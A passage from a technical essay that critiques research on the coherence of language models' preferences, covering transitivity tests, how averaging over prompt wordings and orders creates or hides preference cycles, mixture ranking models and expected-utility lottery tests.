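This could explain an odd result for the base version of GLM-4.5, which the researchers scored by token probabilities. Its isotonic R² was 0.964, among the highest, but its strict monotonicity was only 10.1%. If they did not round the probabilities, a fall of 0.001 would count as a failure. 87.4% of the model's curves had a significant rising trend, which counts against the explanation their appendix suggests, that the curves run in the wrong direction. In the slides for *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi and colleagues treat the low score as strong support for the view that base models are mixtures of many personas, but they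 should first rule out the scoring method as the cause.

Temperature 0 also affects the Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which treats repeated answers as independent. Suppose a deterministic model picks the ladder option only at step 7 and only when it comes first. If that answer is repeated ten times, the data contain ten successes, all at the top step, and the trend is highly significant. But the model has given only 14 distinct answers, and only one is a success. A single success would land on the top step by chance one time in seven.

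### Adding the missing baseline

The strict score needs a comparison with a simulated chooser that is coherent but as variable as the model. The method that Chawla and colleagues used for transitivity, which simulates answers from a fitted curve that never falls, can be adapted to ladders:

1. Write several equivalent wordings of each step and ask about all of them at temperature 1, in both orders.
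2. For each ladder, rival and order, fit the closest curve that never falls.
3. Estimate how much the win rate varies between wordings of the same step.
4. Simulate the same number of answers from the fitted curves, including the variation between wordings, and calculate strict monotonicity.
5. Repeat the simulation 1,000 times and compare the results with the model's score.

A model's score of 60% is only slightly worse than coherent behavior if the simulated chooser passes on 65% of curves, but it is a serious failure if the simulated chooser passes on 95%. The baseline is somewhat lenient because fitting a curve that never falls turns each real dip into a flat stretch, where simulated answers often dip by chance.

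A dip creates a preference cycle only if the win rate against the rival falls from above one half for the worse version to below one half for the better one. Ajayi and colleagues describe a failure as such a cycle, in which the model prefers the better version to the worse one, the worse one to the rival, and the rival to the better one. But suppose a model picks step 5 over step 4 in 98% of answers, step 5 over a rival in 80%, and step 4 over the same rival in 90%. Its majority choices still rank step 5 first, step 4 second and the rival last, so there is no cycle. The dip does violate moderate stochastic transitivity, which would require step 5 to beat the rival at least 90% of the time.

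At temperature 0, position bias alone could make the win rate fall from 1 to 0.5 if the bias is stronger for the better version. Researchers should therefore report falls from above one half to below it separately.

### Reasoning and value categories

Reasoning raised strict monotonicity in five of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested both ways. The share of curves with a significant rising trend fell in all six:

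| Model | Strict monotonicity, off → on | Significant trend, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% → 58.2% | 86.1% → 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% → 74.3% | 82.3% → 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% → 58.6% | 77.2% → 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% → 80.1% | 63.5% → 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% → 74.0% | 89.6% → 74.3% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% → 70.7% | 79.1% → 75.8% |

One possible reason is that reasoning flattens some curves, which then pass the strict test without showing a trend. Flattening cannot explain all of the gain for GPT-5.4 Nano. Without reasoning, at most 25.3% of its curves were both monotone and significantly rising. With reasoning, the table's shares of monotone curves and significantly rising curves add up to 135%, so at least 35.0% were both. For the other models, the published figures are not enough to tell whether flattening explains the whole gain.

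The comparison also changes both the reasoning setting and the prompt. The reasoning prompt tells the model to take its time and specifies a different answer format. Running this prompt with reasoning off would separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of reasoning.

Scores varied widely between categories of outcomes. With reasoning, average strict monotonicity rose from 68% to 89% for life and species, but only from 38% to 39% for personal freedom and from 40% to 43% for religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that models are less coherent on topics where their training data contain real disagreement, and that reasoning helps least on those topics.

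The evidence for this is thin, because the three categories contain only three, one and four ladders. All 30 curves from the religion ladder use the same seven descriptions, so one badly written step could lower the whole category's score. With reasoning, Opus 4.6 improved from 43% to 47% on religion and GPT-5.4 from 7% to 10%, a gain of one curve out of 30 for each model.

### Are the better versions really better?

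A low score can also mean that the ladder is wrong. Language models wrote the ladders and made the final checks. The property check was lenient, dropping a ladder only if all ten of GPT-5.5's verdicts were "suspect" for each of at least four neighboring pairs. Of the 146 ladders, nine passed outright and 115 were inconclusive but stayed in, so at least 91 of the final 100 were inconclusive.

The original wording at step 4 may also cause dips. In the happiness ladder it has seven words, while step 3 has 22 and step 5 has 29. A model that tends to choose detailed descriptions could therefore choose step 4 less often than step 3. GLM-4.5's curve for this ladder against the alligator does dip at step 4. If dips across all the ladders cluster between steps 3 and 4, the wording is a likely cause, and rewriting step 4 to be about as long as the other steps would test this.

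The same curve also dips between steps 6 and 7. Step 7 adds that the happiness is strong enough to cause involuntary laughter or tears, which a model might reasonably find less appealing. Many good things have a best amount, such as the warmth of a room or the dose of a medicine. Outcomes about US politics and policies make up 29 of the 100 ladders, and whether a stronger version of a policy is better can depend on one's politics. Ajayi and colleagues excluded time spent on books, films and games because of diminishing returns. But diminishing returns would flatten a curve rather than make it fall, since ten films are still no worse than nine, even if the tenth adds little.

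The solution is to rank the steps by each model's own direct comparisons. If a model prefers step 6 to step 7 directly and also chooses step 6 more often against rivals, its choices are consistent with each other and contradict only the ladder author's ranking. A drop in win rate from one step to the next counts against coherence when the model prefers the later step in direct comparisons.

Such reversals do occur in the published results. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 answered every direct question as intended for 70 of the 100 ladders, but only 41.3% of all its curves were monotone. Even if every monotone curve came from those 70 ladders, at least 41% of the curves for those ladders would contain a dip. The model gave one-letter answers at temperature 0, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain so many dips. Some may be near-ties that a small change in wording would reverse, but the published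 scores do not show how many.

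## Several orderings behind one average

Researchers usually pool answers before scoring them. They combine both option orders to cancel position bias, several wordings to reduce wording effects, and repeated samples to estimate a probability. But pooling can make coherent answers look incoherent, because answers that follow a ranking under each wording can form a cycle when combined. It can also produce a consistent ranking from answers that cycle under every wording.

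### How averaging creates cycles and rankings

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described the voting paradox behind the earlier dissertation advisor example. Three voters can each have a consistent ranking and still produce a majority cycle. A language model's answers across three wordings can also form a majority cycle if each wording leads it to a different ranking.

With choice probabilities instead of votes, two wordings are enough. In this table, wordings A and B use numbers from Wasson and colleagues, applied to the horse, the kayak and the $10:

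| | Horse over kayak | Kayak over $10 | Horse over $10 | Majority choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording A | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 | Ranking: horse, kayak, $10 |
| Wording B | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.00 | Ranking: kayak, $10, horse |
| Average of A and B | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.45 | Cycle |
| Wording C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.30 | Cycle |
| Wording D | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.90 | Cycle in the other direction |
| Average of C and D | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.60 | Ranking: horse, kayak, $10 |

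A researcher who saw only the average of A and B would report incoherent preferences, and one who saw only the average of C and D would report a ranking that the model doesn't follow under either wording.

The average of C and D also fits a mixture of rankings, although neither wording does, so pooling can produce a pass on the mixture test when each wording fails it. If the choices under every wording fit a mixture of rankings, their average always fits one too, because the separate mixtures can be combined into a larger one.

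Pooling can only create cycles up to a certain strength. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) derives this limit for choices pooled from different people, and the same arithmetic applies to wordings. If the answers under every wording fit a mixture of rankings, the three choice probabilities along a pooled cycle average at most 2/3. If the answers only satisfy weak stochastic transitivity under every wording, the average is at most 5/6. So if each option beats the next 90% of the time in the pooled data, the answers under at least one wording must cycle on their own.

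### Seven moral principles in twelve conditions

Wasson and colleagues looked for this effect in five language models. They used seven principles from moral foundations theory, a psychological account of moral judgment: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. For each principle, they used six one-sentence vignettes, each describing a violation. In one for physical care, a driver swerves to run over a squirrel. In one for loyalty, a coach's wife sponsors a bake sale for her husband's rival team.

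The vignettes form six blocks, ordered from most to least severe according to human raters, and each block has one vignette for each of seven principles. The researchers showed each model two vignettes from the same block and asked which was morally worse. Each block has 21 possible pairs, and the researchers presented each pair in both orders and kept the results separate. Each model therefore has 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities, one for each combination of block and order.

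They tested each set in three ways. The 50% test is weak stochastic transitivity. The 90% test requires the model to follow one ranking with probability at least 0.9 on every pair. A set passes the mixture test if some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces the probabilities.

| Model | Sets that pass at 50% | Sets that pass at 90% | Sets that fit a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
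| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All five | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Random choices among seven options form a ranking only 0.24% of the time, so the 36 passes at the 50% level are far more than chance would produce, though few of the rankings are firm.

The mixture result of 13 of 60 is weak evidence that the models lack rankings. Si shows that with seven or more options, even a chooser who uses a single scale and satisfies strong stochastic transitivity can fail the mixture test. In Si's example, choices are nearly certain between options three or more ranks apart and nearly even between closer ones. The test is also very sensitive when applied to exact token probabilities. Probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.997 describe an almost perfect ranking, but they violate the triangle inequality because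 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.997 is 1.001, above the limit of 1. Four of the eight sets that passed at 90% failed the mixture test, and Wasson and colleagues don't state how small a violation they ignored.

### What reversing the order changed

Reversing the two vignettes changed the ranking, or the triplets that violated transitivity, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity block. That count treats a swap of two neighboring principles the same as a complete reversal. The published rankings allow a finer comparison for the 14 combinations in which the choices formed a ranking in both orders:

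| Model | Blocks with a ranking in both orders | Pairs that changed places, out of 21 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 0 to 2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 18 and 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 17 and 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 | 20 |

GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek kept nearly the same ranking, while the other three models' rankings almost reversed. If swapping the order of a pair changes the winner, the model picked the same slot both times, so position seems to have decided nearly every pair in these blocks.

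In the fifth severity block, with the original order, Gemini's ranking is identical to GPT-5.2's, which would be an odd coincidence if Gemini were choosing mostly by position. A scoring error that credited choices in the reversed prompts to the wrong vignette would also produce mirror-image rankings. The team has published the token probabilities, so other researchers can check for this error.

### What averaging the twelve sets produced

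Wasson and colleagues then averaged each model's 12 probabilities for every pair of principles. On these averages, four of the five models passed both the 50% test and the mixture test, although none passed at 90%. All four ranked violations of physical care as the worst and violations of loyalty as the least bad, and GPT-5.2 and Gemini had identical rankings. Gemini's averages fit a mixture of rankings even though none of its 12 separate sets of probabilities did.

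Averaging had the opposite effect on Llama 4. Each of its 12 sets contains at most five triplets that violate transitivity, but their average contains 11.

The researchers call the agreement between models an aggregation artifact and write that the averaged rankings match none of the individual sets. This is true of Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, but GPT-5.2's averaged ranking matches its ranking in the fourth severity block in both orders.

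Averaging the human severity ratings for each principle puts physical care first, followed by sanctity, emotional care, fairness, liberty, authority and loyalty. The averaged ranking of GPT-5.2 and Gemini is the same except that emotional care and liberty swap places. The models' averages may therefore reflect how bad these particular vignettes are, and would then be weak evidence of how the models weigh the principles behind them.

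The vignettes differ in more than the principle they violate. In the fourth block, a morgue employee violates sanctity by eating pizza off a dead body, and a man violates emotional care by canceling a blind date as soon as he sees the woman. A model with one fixed ranking of all 42 vignettes would appear to rank the principles differently from block to block. Reversing the order leaves the vignettes unchanged, so changes under reversal are better evidence of instability than differences between blocks. All the results come from first-token probabilities with reasoning turned off, and models that reason first might answer differently.

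### A model with several orderings

Chawla and colleagues try to recover separate orderings from pooled choices. They start from their finding that seven open-weight models violate strong stochastic transitivity by more than a simulated chooser that scores options on a single scale, even when the wording and option order are fixed.

The labels could still contribute. According to the published pseudocode, the program draws two random letters for each pair and keeps each option's letter the same for every wording and both orders. If a model favors some letters, the same option benefits each time. Suppose x, y and z have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the letters add 1 to the log-odds of x over y but subtract 1 from those of x over z. The probabilities of choosing x over y, y over z and x over z are then 0.88, 0.73 and 0.73. This violates the strong condition, which requires the last figure to be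 at least 0.88, even though the scores are consistent. Chawla and colleagues describe a control for this but report only the controls for wording and order.

Their statement that all random utility models satisfy the strong condition applies only to models in which each option's noise is independent and drawn from the same distribution. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) classes others, such as the nested logit, as moderate utility models. In the broadest sense, a random utility model is any probability distribution over rankings, and Si notes that such a model can violate even the weak condition. The shortfall is therefore evidence against a single scale with uniform noise, but not against random utility in general.

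The alternative that Chawla and colleagues propose is a mixture Bradley–Terry model. For each answer, the language model draws one of several orderings, where ordering k has weight w(k). It then flips a coin with probability α(k) and otherwise follows that ordering's Bradley–Terry scores:

P(x chosen) = Σ w(k) × [α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × P(x chosen under ordering k)].

This model is a random utility model in the broad sense, because each of its parts is equivalent to a mixture of rankings. It can produce majority cycles, but it can't violate the triangle inequality, no matter how many orderings it includes.

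To summarize the weights, Chawla and colleagues calculate an effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ w(k) ln w(k)). Two orderings with equal weight give 2, and weights of 90% and 10% give about 1.4. For human answers about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice, the fitted weights were 59%, 26% and 15%, for an effective number of about 2.6. The most common human ordering protects children and pregnant women, and the next protects doctors and executives. These data combine many people, so it is unsurprising to find several orderings. The results for language models were:

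| Question | Models with more than one ordering | Highest effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Whom should the car sacrifice? | 6 of 7 | 4.9 |
| Which joke is funnier? | 5 of 7 | 3.5 |
| Which city has more people? | 4 of 7 | 4.9 |
| Which isotope has the longer half-life? | 4 of 7 | 4.5 |

The highest numbers are uncertain. The fit allows at most five orderings, and in simulations it recovered up to four orderings well but was less accurate with five. A value of 4.9 could therefore mean five orderings, more than five, or a poor fit. The fitting procedure also converged poorly for four of the 28 combinations of model and question, including the one that gave 3.5.

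The main evidence for the mixture is that it often predicts choices on unseen pairs better than a single scale does, with the largest gains on the sacrifice and half-life questions. Random letters can't explain these gains, because each unseen pair has its own. But Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with single-scale models, and another model that permits cycles might predict equally well.

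Several orderings also can't explain all the violations. In nine of the 28 combinations, the fit found essentially one ordering, but excess violations of strong transitivity remained. They were tiny for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, but for OLMo 3 7B on half-lives the typical excess shortfall was 0.077, among the larger ones in the study. Something else must cause the violations in these nine cases, perhaps the letters, or noise that affects some pairs more than others.

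### Several orderings of city populations

The questions about cities and isotopes have correct answers, so several orderings of the cities or isotopes can't represent several sets of values. In the most heavily weighted ordering for DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver ranks 41st of 50 cities by population. In two others, with weights of 29% and 12%, it ranks third. Denver is the 19th largest city in the United States. Qwen 2.5 14B had a similar problem with Louisville.

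Chawla and colleagues call this structured confusion. They report that 13.8% of the triplets including Denver violate the strong condition, but they give this model's overall rate as 5.7% in one place and 42% in another, so it is unclear whether Denver stands out.

The fitted model cannot move one city on its own, so it needs another complete ranking of all 50 cities to represent doubt about Denver's size. An effective number of 3 can therefore mean three different views of the whole list, or one view with a few misplaced items. Similarly, on moral questions, a language model that is unsure what "executive" implies about a person's age could seem to switch between moral outlooks.

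A low number of orderings isn't a sign of knowledge either. Three models had a single ordering on half-lives. Chawla and colleagues attribute this to the models lacking the partial knowledge that leads others to give several conflicting answers.

### Explanations for the violations

Psychologists have had a similar dispute about people. In *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) re-examined participants whom an earlier study had labeled intransitive. They used weak stochastic transitivity and the mixture model instead of that study's index. In *Reply to Davis-Stober et al*, Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016) argued that the violations they had found in a different experiment were not aggregation artifacts.

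Chawla and colleagues favor the explanation that a language model has plural preferences. They describe the model as a "parliament of thoughts" in which different perspectives produce different answers. Training on text by millions of authors makes this plausible for moral questions, but the results for cities show that the same statistical pattern can arise without any difference in values.

A ranking can also depend on context for good reasons, as the advisor's did. This could explain why Wasson and colleagues found different rankings in different severity blocks. It doesn't explain violations that persist within one fixed wording. It also doesn't explain rankings that flip when the order of two vignettes is reversed, since order is no reason to judge them differently.

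Another explanation is that the model compares options on several dimensions, which makes some pairs harder to compare than others. Si gives an example from an experiment on snacks. People chose KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time, M&M's over fruit snacks 58% of the time, and KitKat over fruit snacks 61% of the time. The strong condition requires at least 84% for the last pair. Perhaps chocolate and fruit are hard to compare. But the percentages also fit a population in which everyone has a firm ranking:

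- 58% rank KitKat first, then M&M's, then fruit snacks
- 23% rank fruit snacks first, then KitKat, then M&M's
- 16% rank fruit snacks first, then M&M's, then KitKat
- 3% rank KitKat first, then fruit snacks, then M&M's

In this experiment and one other, Si found that differences between people explained the data better than difficult comparisons did. This doesn't carry over directly to a single language model, because people obviously differ in taste, but whether one model has several preferences is still an open question.

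Some direct evidence supports comparison by dimension. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, gave 20 models Tversky's gambles and similar ones. Of the 330 cycles, 222 ran in the direction Tversky predicted for people who compare the prizes and the chances separately, and 108 ran the opposite way. If the cycles were pure noise, the two directions should be about equally common. One model, Qwen 3 30B, produced 54 of the 222, but the difference remains without it.

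Correlated noise, as in the earlier example of the horse and the kayak with an extra $50, is the hardest explanation to rule out. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish it from several orderings. The two explanations are partly different descriptions of the same thing, because drawing a new ranking for each answer is one way for the utilities of many options to vary together.

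### Data that would separate the explanations

One test needs only the choice probabilities for complete triplets, measured under one fixed wording and option order. For options A, B and C, it adds the probabilities of choosing A over B, B over C, and C over A. If the sum is reliably greater than 2, no mixture of rankings with fixed weights can produce these probabilities, which rules out the mixture Bradley–Terry model with any number of orderings. A smaller sum is consistent with several orderings but does not confirm them.

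Asking a model to rank three options in one reply provides information that separate pairwise choices can't. For example, a split model might rank the horse, the kayak and the $10 in that order in half of its replies and in reverse in the other half, while a random model chooses by coin flip. Both would choose each option half the time in every pair, so no analysis of independent pairwise choices could tell them apart. When ranking all three, the split model would use only two of the six possible orders, while the random model would use all six.

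If a model switches between coherent orderings, seeing its recent choices might keep it on one of them. Song and colleagues tested this with twelve models by including each model's ten most recent choices in the prompt. On average, the number of conditions that satisfied weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30, and the number that fit a mixture fell from 26.4 to 16.7. This counts against the simple idea that context fixes the ordering, but it doesn't refute plural preferences, because the prompt listed the choices by letter and the models may have reacted to the pattern of letters instead of the gambles.

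A researcher can test for comparison by dimension by using options that differ in only one respect, such as people of different ages but the same profession. If conflicts between dimensions cause the violations, these options should produce far fewer.

A claim that a model has plural values also needs evidence beyond its choices. Chawla and colleagues suggest examining the model's reasoning texts or internal activations. If its reasoning consistently cited vulnerability when it chose to protect children, and social contribution when it chose to protect doctors, the orderings would look more like moral outlooks. Adding factual questions about the same options would show how much of the variation comes from misunderstanding the options.

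### When averaging is legitimate

Averaging over option order is reasonable for estimating a preference without position bias, because the order doesn't affect which outcome is better. Averaging over wordings is also reasonable for estimating how often a model would choose x across a defined set of prompts. A company might want this average if it expects users to phrase a question in five equally common ways. But the average describes the mix of prompts, and there may be no user for whom the model follows the averaged ranking.

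Averaging across conditions is a problem when a researcher treats coherence in the average as a property of each condition. Testing each condition separately and comparing the rankings is safer. If the rankings differ no more between conditions than between repeated runs of the same condition, pooling the conditions adds precision.

Reporting results separately for each option order can also mislead. In their stricter tests, which required choice probabilities of at least 0.75 or 0.9, Song and colleagues found many more passes before combining the two orders than after. The extra passes could come from choosing by position rather than from firm preferences that averaging hid. If the prompts always list gamble A before B, B before C and so on, a model that always picks the first gamble produces a firm and perfectly transitive ranking. Reversing every pair produces the opposite ranking, equally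 firm, and averaging the two gives an even split.

A coherence score therefore needs to come with the number of pairs whose winner changes between conditions. For GPT-5.2 in the fourth severity block, that number is 0 of 21, so averaging over the two orders preserves the ranking. For Gemini in the fifth block, it is 20 of 21, so no single ranking can describe both orders.

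## Lotteries and exchange rates

A fitted scale might place a horse at 9, a kayak at 4 and $10 at 0. The gap is 5 between the horse and the kayak, and 4 between the kayak and the $10. Only on an interval scale, where differences can be compared as they can for temperatures in degrees Celsius, would this mean that the model's preference for the horse over the kayak is slightly stronger than its preference for the kayak over the $10.

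Firm choices determine only the order of the options, so the square roots of these numbers (3, 2 and 0) fit every choice equally well. But on that scale, the gap between the kayak and the $10 is the larger of the two.

A choice that involves chance can tell the two scales apart. A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. According to the expected utility property, the utility of a lottery equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes:

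U(L) = Σ p(o) × U(o).

Suppose a lottery offers an even chance of the horse or the $10. Its utility on the first scale is 4.5, so the model should choose it over the kayak, which has a utility of 4. On the square-root scale, the lottery's utility is 1.5 and the kayak's is 2, so the model should choose the kayak.

### Continuity and independence

In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when a utility function with this property exists. Preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two more axioms. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested language models on all four. In plain words, the two new ones are:

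- Continuity: if the chooser prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M.
- Independence: mixing L and M with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which of them the chooser prefers.

If all four axioms hold, only the zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary. The values 9, 4 and 0 could become 19, 9 and 1, but not 3, 2 and 0.

Continuity also suggests a way to measure the gaps between utilities. An experimenter can set the utility of the $10 at 0 and the horse at 1, then offer the model a choice between a kayak and a lottery that gives the horse with probability p and the $10 otherwise. The value of p that makes the model indifferent is the kayak's utility. It would be 0.44 for a chooser whose utilities follow the first scale and 0.67 for one whose utilities follow the square-root scale.

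Even these gaps reflect the chooser's attitude to risk as well as the strength of its preferences. A cautious chooser might require a 67% chance of the horse simply because it dislikes gambling.

### How the noise model sets the spacing

Mazeika and colleagues instead used a Thurstonian model to infer the spacing of their scale from choice probabilities. If a model picks the horse over the kayak 95% of the time and the kayak over the $10 only 55% of the time, an equal-variance fit puts a larger gap between the horse and the kayak than between the kayak and the $10. This inference is sound only if the noise in the answers has the form the researcher assumed.

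An equal-variance Thurstonian model infers the wrong utilities for a chooser that counts every life equally and wants to save as many as possible, but judges numbers imprecisely. If the chooser multiplies each number it sees by a new random factor whose logarithm is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, it picks 20 lives over 10 about 84% of the time, and 200 over 100 equally often. The model therefore gives both pairs the same utility gap and produces a logarithmic scale, although the chooser values the extra 100 lives ten times as much as the extra 10. More choices between sure outcomes could not reveal the mistake, because the logarithmic scale predicts all of their probabilities correctly.

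This chooser values a lottery with an even chance of saving 10 or 1,000 people as much as saving 505 people for certain, because 505 is the average. On the logarithmic scale, the lottery is instead equal to saving 100 people for certain, because 100 is ten times 10 and 1,000 is ten times 100. The chooser therefore fails the lottery test even though it maximizes the expected number of lives saved.

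Two errors can also cancel out. A chooser with the same imprecise judgment might treat an even chance of the larger number as a 9% chance. It would then value the lottery at about 100 lives and pass the test.

A lottery test on a fitted scale therefore checks the noise model and the expected utility property together. To check the property alone, a researcher could measure utilities with one set of lotteries and use those utilities to predict choices between other lotteries.

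### The lottery test in *Utility Engineering*

Mazeika et al. added two kinds of lottery to a set of ordinary outcomes. Explicit lotteries state the probabilities, as in "50% chance of $100, 50% chance of $0". Implicit lotteries describe an uncertain event and leave the model to judge the probabilities. One example is a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028, which could happen with any of several candidates.

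The researchers used the model's choices to estimate a utility for each lottery, as they did for other outcomes. They then calculated the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the lottery's possible outcomes and took the absolute difference between the two numbers. The mean absolute error is the average of these differences over all the lotteries. They report that in the strongest models they tested, this error is small enough to suggest that the expected utility property roughly holds.

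The size of this error depends on how far apart the utilities are. Halving every utility halves the error. A model that chooses at random in every pair gives all outcomes and lotteries the same true utility, so its error is zero apart from sampling noise.

A model can score fairly well just by rating each lottery somewhere between its outcomes. If the outcomes' utilities follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, two random outcomes are 1.13 apart on average. A model that placed every 50/50 lottery at a random point between its two outcomes would have a mean absolute error of 0.28. A model that ignored the stated probabilities and always used the midpoint would have no error on 50/50 lotteries and an error of 0.34 on 80/20 lotteries.

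Varying the probabilities while keeping the outcomes fixed makes the test much harder to pass by accident. As the chance of the better outcome rises from 0 to 1, the lottery's utility should rise in a straight line from the worse outcome's utility to the better one's. The midpoint chooser would produce a flat line with a jump at each end.

Another problem with lotteries over money is that the model can multiply the probability by the amount and treat a 50% chance of $100 as $50. If the fitted utility of money rises in a straight line, this calculation produces a perfect score, which is evidence only that the model can multiply. If the fitted utilities are 0 for nothing, 7 for $50 and 10 for $100, the same calculation produces an error, because the model rates the lottery at 7 when its expected utility is 5. A lottery over a horse and a kayak is more informative because the prompt contains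 no amounts to average.

Implicit lotteries avoid this shortcut, but they require the researcher to know what the model believes. If three possible Democratic candidates have utilities of 2, 1 and −1, any rating of a Democratic win between −1 and 2 fits some set of probabilities. An error could come from wrong probabilities just as easily as from a failure of expected utility. A small error could simply mean that the model rates the party's victory and each candidate's victory similarly because both descriptions mention the same party.

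### Testing the axioms directly

Tak and colleagues tested each axiom with its own questions instead of fitting a scale. Models could answer A, B or "Indifferent". To test continuity, they offered a choice between a certain $20 and a lottery that paid $30 with probability p and $10 otherwise. They varied p from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points, and a model passed if it switched between the options only once.

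Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often than models that did not. Tak and colleagues conclude that economic experiments on non-reasoning models lack a proper foundation. However, their prompts for continuity and independence told the model to "maximize your monetary gain", so a model could satisfy both axioms by calculating averages. In the continuity example, the lottery's average payment is $10 + $20 × p, which exceeds $20 when p is above one half.

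The single-switch rule also does not fully test continuity. A chooser that accepts the lottery only when p is 100% switches once and passes. It might insist on certainty however small the risk, which would violate continuity, or it might be indifferent at an untested value such as 97%, which would not. Finer steps would narrow the range but never settle which is true. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions have no content for a finite set of options.

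The published independence example is too easy. Option A gives a 67% chance of $30, option B gives a 67% chance of $20, and both otherwise pay $10. Anyone who likes money should choose A, whether or not their preferences satisfy independence.

A better item would compare $20 for certain with an 80% chance of $30, then divide both chances by four, giving a 25% chance of $20 and a 20% chance of $30. Independence requires the same choice both times, but a cautious chooser may well take the sure $20 in the first case and the 20% chance of $30 in the second. A model told to maximize money would calculate that the $30 gamble has the higher average in both cases ($24 against $20, and $6 against $5) and pick it each time.

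A separate experiment in the same paper left out this instruction. It combined four sure amounts, eight probabilities and ten differences in average value to make 320 choices between a sure payment and a gamble. With reasoning on, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B switched to the gamble almost exactly where its average payment exceeded the sure amount, and the fitted utility of money was nearly linear. If pairwise choices between sums of money gave the same model a curved scale, it would fail the *Utility Engineering* test even though its choices in this experiment were nearly perfect by the standard of average payment.

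The risk attitude was easy to change. When told to act as a frightened person, Qwen3-4B almost never gambled, whatever the odds. Emotional prompts of this kind reduced overall compliance with the axioms only modestly. A model can therefore remain fairly coherent while its utility function changes, so even if it passes an axiom test under one prompt, the utilities measured there may not apply under another.

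### Identical options and irrelevant alternatives

Buchanan and Foster also tested "continuity" and "independence" but defined them differently. Their continuity test moves gradually from one investment to another and checks that the model's preference relative to a third investment reverses along the way. All 12 models got a perfect score. Their independence condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns adding an option to the menu rather than adding a common part to two lotteries.

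The first check used 170 prompts in which options A and B were the same investment. The score is 1 if the model picks each letter equally often and 0 if it always picks the same one. Scores ranged from 0.000 for Gemma 4 31B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite to 0.836 for Llama 3.1 8B. A low score is harmless here because both answers lead to the same investment. But it shows that a model's log-odds between two equally good options can be far from zero in a single prompt, and a fitted scale would show a gap between them unless the researcher corrected for position.

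For the irrelevant alternatives, they added an option C that was worse than both A and B. This should not change the odds between A and B. The score is

2 / (1 + exp(|D|)),

where D is the change in the log-odds. It equals 1 when nothing changes. Scores ranged from 0.122 to 0.920, and all but one of the 12 models scored even lower on the identical-options test. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is more stable than their intensity. If the odds between two options depend on what else is on the menu, the gap that a researcher infers from those odds does too.

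The scores are a poor way to compare models, however, because D is in raw log-odds. Suppose that adding option C shrinks every gap by 10%. A model with a gap of 0.5 between A and B loses 0.05 and scores 0.98, while a model with a gap of 20 loses 2 and scores 0.24. The seven open-weight models follow this pattern closely:

| Model | Log-odds per unit of fitted utility | Score for irrelevant alternatives |
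|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.482 | 0.122 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.632 | 0.322 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.311 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.249 | 0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.162 | 0.763 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.098 | 0.824 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.039 | 0.920 |

Except for Gemma 2, more decisive models had lower scores. Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position explains the low scores. They may be partly right, but decisiveness alone could produce most of this ordering. Reporting the change as a share of the original gap would remove the effect of decisiveness.

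Their investment data also provide little evidence about whether the models maximize expected utility. The fitted formula is expected return minus β times the expected squared return, which is a form of expected utility. It explains 89% to 98% of the variation in the open-weight models' log-odds. A formula that subtracts β times the variance instead would violate the independence axiom, because variance is not a probability-weighted average. But at β = 0.004, a typical estimate, the two formulas never differ by more than 1.3 percentage points of return for the investments in the study, so choices that closely fit one will usually fit the other.

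### What an Allais pattern shows

The most famous evidence against expected utility comes from the economist Maurice Allais, who published this kind of problem in 1953:

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| First pair | $1 million for certain | 10% chance of $5 million, 89% chance of $1 million, 1% chance of nothing |
| Second pair | 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing | 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing |

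Many people choose A in the first pair and B in the second. In both pairs, a chooser who maximizes expected utility prefers A only if

0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.01 × U(nothing).

Such a chooser should therefore prefer A both times or B both times. Switching is usually seen as a violation of independence, the principle that a part shared by both options should not affect the choice. The shared part is an 89% chance of $1 million in the first pair and an 89% chance of nothing in the second.

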